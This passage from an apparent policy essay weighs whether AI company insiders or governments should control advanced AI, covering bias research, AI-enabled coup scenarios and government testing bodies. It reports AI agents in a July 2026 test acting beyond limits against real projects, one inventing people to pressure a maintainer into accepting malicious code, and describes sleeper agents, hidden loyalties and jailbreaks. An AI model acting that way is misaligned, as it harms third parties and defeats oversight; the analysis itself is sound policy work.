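The same researchers then tested whether people could set a bias aside when they were paid to. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of its value. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to that of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but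 their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Advisers on a fixed fee were about as biased as those who earned more when their client did well. In another experiment, advisers who never met their clients still favoured them. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for somebody biases private judgement more than money does. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of money. Still, the result suggests that a company could take away its safety staff's shares and leave much of their bias in place.

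An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), calls the process "moral seduction", meaning that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, an insider's sincerity is no evidence that she has not been compromised.

### Why a warning is not enough

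Warning people about this bias may not correct it. Spamann reminded some of his students that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no difference that he could detect. When Babcock and two colleagues told negotiators about the bias, the negotiators expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Insiders and officials probably also expect bias in each other but not in themselves.

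A more demanding exercise worked better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the motorcycle case again with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Of the pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The exercise also reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award from about $21,800 to $4,700.

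Later results are less encouraging. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tried the same exercise on 468 students from twelve law schools. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but did not remove the bias in their views of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practising lawyers in which the exercise failed altogether. The researchers who ran that study suggested that people with more invested in a real case may resist correction.

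An AI company may well improve its staff's forecasts by asking them to list the ways a model could fail. But this may do little to improve their view of whether it is fair for insiders to keep control, and events will seldom prove that view wrong.

### What happens to honest people who gain power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders, who alone decided how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose a payout that shrank the group's total but increased their own share. In a first study of 478 people, leaders made more of these corrupt choices when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom to choose the payouts.

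A second study of 240 people followed leaders over time, including people who had endorsed honest conduct before they gained power. Those who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This counts against the fourth premise of the insider argument, which relies on the character of the people in charge. However, dividing small sums in a laboratory is very different from running a company, and these leaders answered to nobody. The result is therefore weak evidence about an executive whose board can dismiss her or a minister who has to face a court.

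A related idea, moral licensing, would be even more awkward if it were well established. It holds that people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards. Someone who gave up a comfortable career to work on AI safety might then feel entitled to some leeway. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had students write a story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Students who used the flattering words gave about $1 on average, compared with about $5 for the others.

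That experiment had only 46 students, and its finding has not held up well. Blanken and colleagues repeated work from the same paper with much larger samples in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) and found no such effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed dozens of moral licensing studies, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Depending on the method, their estimates ranged from zero to about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. This evidence is too weak to support a case against AI insiders.

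### Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power

In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined early humans who overthrew a corrupt chief in the sincere belief that they would rule better, then took the chief's privileges for themselves and left more children than their neighbours. Their descendants would inherit both the sincere belief and the later behaviour. If power corrupts well-meaning people in this way, he argued, a person's feeling that she ought to take power for everyone's good is poor evidence that she ought to, because she would have the feeling whether or not it was right.

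Yudkowsky concluded that people should refuse to cheat their way into power for the good of the group, even when doing so really would benefit the group. He based this rule on consequences, because he thought that people who make an exception whenever the case seems strong enough will do more harm than people who never make one. He allowed that an artificial mind with no tendency to be corrupted might not need the rule.

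The evolutionary story is speculation, and the experiments support it only loosely. The rule, though, depends only on the weaker claim that people who take power with good intentions often misjudge what they will do with it, and history has plenty of examples. A harder problem is deciding what counts as cheating. A company that builds a model lawfully and declines to hand it over has not seized anything, so it has not broken the rule. But the rule applies fully to insiders who hide a capability from a regulator entitled to know about it, or who plan a pivotal act.

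The argument applies just as well to a president who decides that only he can be trusted with the technology and takes it without legal authority.

### What a bias does and does not prove

None of this shows that the insider argument is wrong. Insiders could be biased in favour of keeping control and still be right that a particular government would misuse it, just as a surgeon who earns more by operating may recommend an operation that the patient needs.

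The insiders may have excellent reasons for keeping control, but their bias makes their conviction alone weak evidence for an outsider. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping control is right in half of all cases, and that impartial judges recommend it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. Their recommendation would raise an outsider's confidence from 50% to 90%. If people who benefit from control recommend it in 90% of the cases where it is right but 60% of those where it is wrong, their recommendation would raise the outsider's confidence only to 60%.

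Officials also have an interest in controlling AI. A defence ministry gains power and money if it takes charge, and an agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to find new dangers. Their belief that they should decide therefore deserves as much scepticism as the insiders' belief.

If both sides are biased, a second approval is more useful when their biases point in different directions. The public tends to blame a regulator for an accident, and investors tend to blame a company's managers for a delay, so each side has a reason to look for problems the other would rather overlook. In the worked example, the government's check was more useful once commercial pressure had made the company careless. The benefit disappears when both sides want the same thing, as the Atomic Energy Commission and its congressional overseers did. The same could happen with a president who wants a powerful weapon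 and a company that wants to sell him one.

### How AI could remove the usual correction

People in power have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and some of those people object. Peter Buxtun took the Tuskegee documents to a journalist, and OceanGate's director of marine operations complained to a federal agency. The OceanGate complaint failed, as objections often do, but a leader who loses enough staff cannot continue.

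Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It describes three ways a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state. All three require AI well beyond what existed at the time.

One is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders or strike, but AI systems and robots that did their jobs might never refuse. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. Nobody in the scenario is planning a coup, but the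 company ends up with AI engineers that will do unethical things if they are legal, and some of those things could make a later coup possible.

Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems could tell them to build a successor that was secretly loyal to him. That successor could pass the loyalty on to later systems, one of which could eventually run part of an army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a signal appears. An inspector might not find such a loyalty, especially if the company's technology was far ahead of the inspector's.

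A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. It would then have the equivalent of an enormous staff working on weapons, hacking, propaganda or ways around a constitution, with no human employee in a position to warn anyone. Davidson and his colleagues calculate that one developer might run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of an AI worker by 2030, on the large assumption that AI will match the human brain's efficiency. But a few thousand copies would be enough to replace the people at an AI company who might object.

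The paper analyses scenarios without estimating how likely they are. It recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law over any leader, refuse to help with a coup and never plant a hidden loyalty, but it may understate how much this could reduce the danger. An army of such systems might be harder to misuse than an army of frightened conscripts. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the training had worked.

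Insiders and a president can each cite this work as a reason why the other should not control AI. Forethought names company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. In another of its scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority.

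The proposed remedies therefore apply to both companies and governments. Companies would give several independent bodies access to their most capable systems, let auditors search models and training data for hidden loyalties, and secure their computers even against their own executives. Governments would build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. There would be no single national AI project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

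### Training in secret

Secrecy would make each of these routes easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, argued against it in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected a company that built AGI to hide it by default for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether the system was safe, and company leaders and a handful of officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

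Kokotajlo thought this was dangerous even if everyone involved meant well, because the many capable researchers outside the company could not look for mistakes. The experiments on bias add to his point, since a few dozen colleagues who have all rehearsed the same arguments are likely to lean the same way, and adding another from the same team corrects very little. Even if the system worked as intended, a tiny group would hold extraordinary power before the public or most of the legislature knew the system existed.

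The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure could help thieves and provoke rivals to hurry. That is a good reason to hide a model's weights and training methods, but a weaker reason to hide what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Although news of a breakthrough might speed up a race, rivals with good spies will often hear of it anyway, leaving only the public and the legislature uninformed.

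### From "not yet" to never

Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that professionals rarely set out to do wrong. They start with a small decision where the rules are unclear, become comfortable with it, and then have to continue because stopping would mean admitting that they should not have started. An audit professional told the Securities and Exchange Commission that "companies don't start off saying we're going to commit accounting fraud". The laboratory evidence is mixed for Moore and Loewenstein's wider theory that self-interest works automatically while duty takes effort, but their account of gradual escalation fits many of the historical cases.

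An AI company could move in the same way from a sensible reservation to permanent control. Suppose its staff find that a new model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The current government has been using its powers against critics, so the company tells officials as little as the law allows. Many reasonable people would agree with this.

To prevent leaks, managers then limit knowledge of the model to people they trust. They trust those who agreed with the decision, so the employees most likely to question it no longer know enough to do so. Two years later voters elect a different government. Nobody accuses the new ministers of malice, but they know very little about AI, partly because the company has told officials so little. The company used to wait because it distrusted the government's character. Now it waits because it doubts the government's competence, and hardly anyone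 notices that the reason has changed.

Meanwhile the model has helped to build better ones. Handing over a decision now looks more dangerous than it did at the start, because the technology is more powerful and the gap in knowledge between insiders and outsiders is wider. Each delay strengthens the case for another. Eventually AI systems do most of the work that employees used to do, so nobody is left who could make the company reconsider by resigning, and it has taken permanent control without ever deciding to.

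The way people treat unwelcome evidence makes these steps easier. Moore and Loewenstein cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people ask "Can I believe it?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe it?" of one they dislike. An insider who distrusts government will readily accept a senator's foolish question as proof that Congress is hopeless, but will accept a competent report from a government laboratory only if there is no good reason to reject it.

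A government can take the same path. It could take over a company's models in an emergency, classify the details, and then decide after the emergency that a foreign rival makes it unsafe to give them back. Some of the steps may be right in either case, but the people taking them are badly placed to judge which, so outsiders need evidence besides their word.

### Signs that outsiders can observe

The table lists five things that people with reasoned doubts about an outside institution can do, and that people who are rationalizing will tend to avoid. It covers conduct because nobody can see whether a belief is sincere, and sincerity would not settle much anyway.

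| What to look for | Reasoned reservation | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that would qualify | The insiders describe a body, existing or proposed, that they would let overrule them | Every candidate turns out to have a disqualifying fault |
| An end date | Their control lapses on a set date or event unless somebody else renews it | They keep control "for now" and decide when that ends |
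| Open evidence | Outsiders can run their own tests and report what they find | The company chooses the tests and summarises the results |
| The missing capacity | They help pay for the expertise they say governments lack | They complain of ignorance and withhold information |
| Costly limits | They accept binding limits that lose them money | They accept limits that cost little, or that hurt rivals more |

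Naming an institution they would yield to makes insiders say what would change their minds, much as listing the weaknesses in their own case does. They have to name it publicly and in advance, because a private list is easy to revise. If the standard rises whenever a government comes close to meeting it, that is a warning sign. The standard must also be one that a real institution could meet, which a world government free of politics is not.

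An end date guards against what happened with nuclear power, where the people who called an independent regulator premature never had to say when it would stop being premature. The danger may be greater when the date arrives than when the insiders chose it, which is a reason to let a legislature or court extend the arrangement. If the insiders could extend it themselves, the date would not limit their control.

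Of these signs, openness with evidence most distinguished the cryptographers from OceanGate. If publishing evidence would be dangerous, a company can show it privately, but the company should not choose who sees it or control what they conclude.

Companies can help pay for a regulator's capacity without choosing who regulates them, as American drug companies do through their review fees. An AI company that lends engineers to a regulator may be helping it, but may also be staffing it with people who will later work for the company, so the company should instead contribute money through a fund it does not control.

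Costly limits are the hardest to fake, but a limit may hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, as David Sacks complained of the rules Anthropic wanted. The cost to the company therefore has to be compared with the cost to its rivals. A company that turns down a lucrative contract on principle shows that it cares about more than money, as Anthropic did when it refused some military uses of Claude. But the refusal doesn't give anyone the power to overrule the company. A limit does that only if somebody else can enforce it after the company has changed its mind.

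Officials who ask for control of AI should have to meet the same five tests. They can say which court may overrule them, when their emergency powers expire and who outside the executive will see the evidence. They can also fund a legislature's own experts and accept limits that deny them a weapon or an advantage over their opponents. If either a government or a company refuses to do any of this, the other side has good reason to resist it.

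## What governments have shown they can do about AI

Governments now have a record on AI that can be used to check the complaints that they are slow, incompetent or malign. As of December 2026, the British government has skilled testers, but they cannot order a company to do anything. The European Union has strong legal powers, but took more than five years to get them. The White House can act within days, but has sidelined the federal office that knows most about the technology.

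### How long a law takes

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the law, and legislators had to add rules for such models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
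| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Developers of new general-purpose models take on legal duties |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the Act. Enforcement was set to begin some time after the Act entered into force, to give companies and officials time to prepare. Five years and three months is still a long time in this field, and Amodei's comparison of political institutions to Treebeard seems fair. But a faster Parliament might have passed the 2021 draft, which left out the models that now cause the most worry, so being able to change the rules later may matter more than passing them quickly.

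The US Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Individual members have changed faster than Congress as a whole. Tabarrok cited Senator Blumenthal's 2023 remark about jobs as a sign of ignorance, but by September 2026 Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

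Governments have moved much faster when they did not need a new law. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that November he announced a government institute to test AI models. In April 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

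The complaint that governments are slow therefore applies more to legislatures than to agencies, which supports giving a regulator standing powers. But AISI's speed is only partial evidence that such a regulator would be fast, because an agency that might have to defend a ban in court would probably need longer than one that only publishes a report.

### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025, it had tested over 30 advanced models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological weapons misuse and found dozens of weaknesses. Some were new routes to a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

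In the spring of 2026, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The Star reports that by then they had found major gaps in every leading model they had tested. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Companies gain little by admitting that outsiders broke their safeguards, so these disclosures are fairly good evidence that outside testers catch problems the companies miss.

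#### An accident during a test

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, using simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, which AISI discovered partly through its own mistakes. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

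AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see the most the models could do. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. A mistake in the instructions also led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. The behaviour began on July 25, but nobody was monitoring the runs live, so it went unnoticed until general security software raised an alert on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

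Insiders can fairly cite this as a case of government testers creating the kind of danger they were looking for. But OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, so the problem was not unique to government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also published an account of its errors, whereas OceanGate blamed its support ship when its submersible's hull cracked. By late September AISI had tested for similar behaviour in simulations and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

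AISI itself is not easy to hold to account. It keeps much of its research private. A parliamentary committee that asked in July to meet the institute waited almost two months for a response, and complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Business and Trade Committee). In July 2026 a minister said AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly). The move may give its warnings more weight, but would also put it closer to politicians who might prefer not to publish them.

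### The American testing centre

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

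CAISI has about $15 million this year. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, but Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington. Transformer also notes that the recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't credit CAISI with any discoveries. This is weak evidence that CAISI lacks skill, since it may report its findings privately. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

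CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mainly from politicians. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department then picked somebody else while Burns was still joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, which some attributed partly to its dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

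In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency, which was helping to set up classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks, but argued that open findings help other researchers. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

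CAISI continued to publish some work. In July it released a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and it also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after the reported ban. In November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

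CAISI has to assess dangerous capabilities and also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Criticising Chinese models in public fits the second job. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role with nuclear reactors. Officials had competent testers and chose to keep them quiet, so the American record supports the complaint about political incentives more than the complaint about incompetence.

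### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models covered by the AI Act. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff in five units, only one of them devoted to AI safety. In 2025 the Office invited outside contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, so it evidently did not expect to do all the testing itself. Contractors can supply skills quickly, but relying on them too heavily carries the risk Boeing's regulator ran.

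### Why governments know less

Governments lack skill partly because AI companies employ the people who have it. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Its senior staff include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. The stake would now be worth far more.

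Some testers on a government "tour of duty" will hope to return to industry, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. But a government that refused to hire anyone from industry would have far fewer experts. Rules on shareholdings and later employment seem a better way to handle this conflict of interest than what the Commerce Department did with Burns.

The companies also control much of the information. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials can see what the models can do. This gives testers far better evidence than a company's own report would, but a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. According to The Star, AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. The institute says that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches,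 so it may know something about the process but not the details.

Officials sometimes depend on industry even for the tests they use to assess AI models. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may still be excellent, but someone without such ties should check that it does not miss dangers the industry would prefer to overlook.

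The US government shares the blame with companies, because it chose to give CAISI so few resources. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). One draft bill would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. House members tried to add more money to another bill, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, as Transformer describes.

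Britain has shown that a government can build real expertise for a modest sum. At its August rate, Anthropic's revenue would cover the annual budget of Britain's AISI in about half a day. But officials need more than money to find out how a company trained its model.

### Europe's powers and the White House Accord

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, so the Commission's powers may not apply where the danger is greatest.

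The White House has preferred voluntary promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that standards for internal controls and board reviews would follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

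This is quick by the standards of self-regulation. The chemical industry took 16 years to require independent certification of every member of Responsible Care, while the AI companies promised auditors within about three months. But each company is to hire its own auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The Accord also lacks the force of law, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that broke a public promise, for deceiving consumers. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

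*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics object that the Accord makes self-regulation state policy, because the government now endorses it, without any vote in Congress, as the way to make AI safe. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) also points out that the administration kept its power to punish the companies. Shortly before the signing, Trump had threatened them with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman revealed a broad investigation of several signatories. Trump then appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies.

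Austin argues that the administration can now approve the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest, including any agreement to slow down. If so, the insiders are right to fear government power, because a company could face antitrust action for being careful. But that is not a reason to oppose a law, because the government can already hurt them, and a statute could at least define what it may punish and give them grounds to challenge the government in court.

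OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. They are modelling it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and that the AI body has no such supervisor. The reactor owners who inspected one another also had a public regulator that could step in.

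### Three bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much officials could inspect and block.

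| Proposal | What the regulator could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Results of evaluations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Results of evaluations | The release of any advanced model until officials approve it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The company's work, through government evaluators stationed inside | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a limit it sets |

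The MONITOR Act comes closest to a two-approval rule. If the regulator were short of staff, companies would have to wait, as laboratories did with their coronavirus tests in February 2020. A power to block has the opposite weakness, because a company can go ahead until somebody objects. In the earlier worked example, a narrow veto works better when officials judge poorly. That would support using the FRONTIER Act's approach at first, but without binding standards companies would struggle to predict what the regulator would block, and courts would have little to judge its decisions against.

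The SAFE AI draft would do the most to inform officials, since evaluators inside a company could see problems that never appear in a report. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the computation models use keeps doubling every four months, as Amodei says, they would be using more than 20 times as much by then. The draft also had only one Republican backer.

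None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, proposed uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Letting states go further protects against a weak or captured federal regulator, though companies may then have to follow several sets of rules.

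All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. According to Transformer, some House members have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere because Commerce's mission could conflict with safety.

### Whom people trust

For its 2025 report *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they do not represent everyone in the field. Pew asked both groups how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

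| Little or no confidence in | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The differences between the rows are small and the questions cover different tasks, so the results don't show that people clearly prefer either side. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may know more about how careful their employers are, or they may favour their own side, as the auditors did in the experiments on bias.

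Despite their distrust of government, both the public and experts worried more that it would regulate AI too little than too much. In a Pew survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts said they worried more that the government would not go far enough, while 21% and 28%, respectively, worried more that it would go too far.

Pollsters in the autumn of 2026 asked more about what people wanted than about whom they trusted. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Because the question about a pause covered both AI development and data centres, someone who mainly disliked having a data centre nearby could have said yes. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".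 Mentioning the slowdown makes the wording fairer, but few people object to the words "independent" and "safety". Austin's summary leaves out the sample sizes and most of the wording.

Pew's survey measured how much people trust "the US government" as a whole, so it cannot show whether the government's testers would find a flaw that OpenAI had missed. It is more relevant to whether the public consents to insiders keeping control. Some insiders say they are keeping decisions on the public's behalf, but the public mostly does not trust the companies to act responsibly and worries more about too little regulation than too much.

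## Two tests between AI companies and the US government

In 2026 the leaders of the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, and punished the company when it refused. That same year the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, asked AI companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and at least some stopped. People who fear that governments will abuse power over AI can point to the dispute over Claude. The encryption request counts against the view that governments are too slow or too ignorant to act.

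### The two limits on Claude

Anthropic said it had worked more closely with the military than any rival. Amodei told CBS News that it was the first AI company to put its models on the government's classified cloud and the first to build custom models for national security. Military and intelligence staff used Claude for cyber operations and combat support, among other work.

Anthropic's two limits covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but not the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. Amodei said the government can legally buy data about people, which had been of little use in bulk until AI could analyse it. He thought fully autonomous weapons might kill civilians or friendly troops. He also worried about one person or a small group commanding an army of 10 million drones, and wanted a discussion first about "who is holding the button and who can say no".

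The Pentagon would accept only a contract that allowed "all lawful use". On surveillance, that term was the whole dispute. If buying and analysing the data is legal, such a contract allows it, and a promise to obey the law would have given Anthropic nothing new.

Jo Ling Kent, who interviewed Amodei for CBS, said the Pentagon had told the network that it agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei replied that the wording the Pentagon sent included phrases such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". If his account of the negotiation is accurate, the Pentagon was offering limits that it could lift whenever it liked.

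Officials gave Anthropic three days to accept their terms. If it refused, they threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritize government orders. The two threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump wrote that the company's selfishness was putting American lives at risk.

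The label stopped other military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies, such as the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. He also said officials were trying to cancel Anthropic's contracts with other parts of the government. He said he would have respected a decision simply to buy from someone else, but he called these measures punitive.

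OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The company accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. Critics pointed out that existing law permits a lot of surveillance, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

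If OpenAI's terms bind the Pentagon, officials gave OpenAI roughly what they had just punished Anthropic for requesting. But the terms may mostly restate the law, in which case OpenAI conceded what Anthropic had refused to. The word "intentionally" allows either reading, because an agency that buys data for one purpose can learn a lot about Americans without intending to.

### Refusing a sale and setting policy

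Anthropic's best argument is that companies may decline to sell a product for a purpose they find wrong, even if the purpose is legal. This argument does not rely on safety expertise. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its products to stop American prisons from using them in executions. Executions were legal in those prisons' states, but Pfizer did not need to show that it understood criminal justice better than the state legislatures did.

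The Pentagon's best argument is that somebody has to decide what the military may do, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide. Congress sets the limits, courts interpret them and voters can remove the president. The Cairo Review describes the military customer as objecting to "a vendor's categorical veto" over lawful uses. Kent made the same point about aircraft, saying that Boeing doesn't tell the armed forces what to do with the planes it sells them. Amodei answered that generals understand planes, which have been around for a long time, but that AI is changing too quickly for them to understand it that way.

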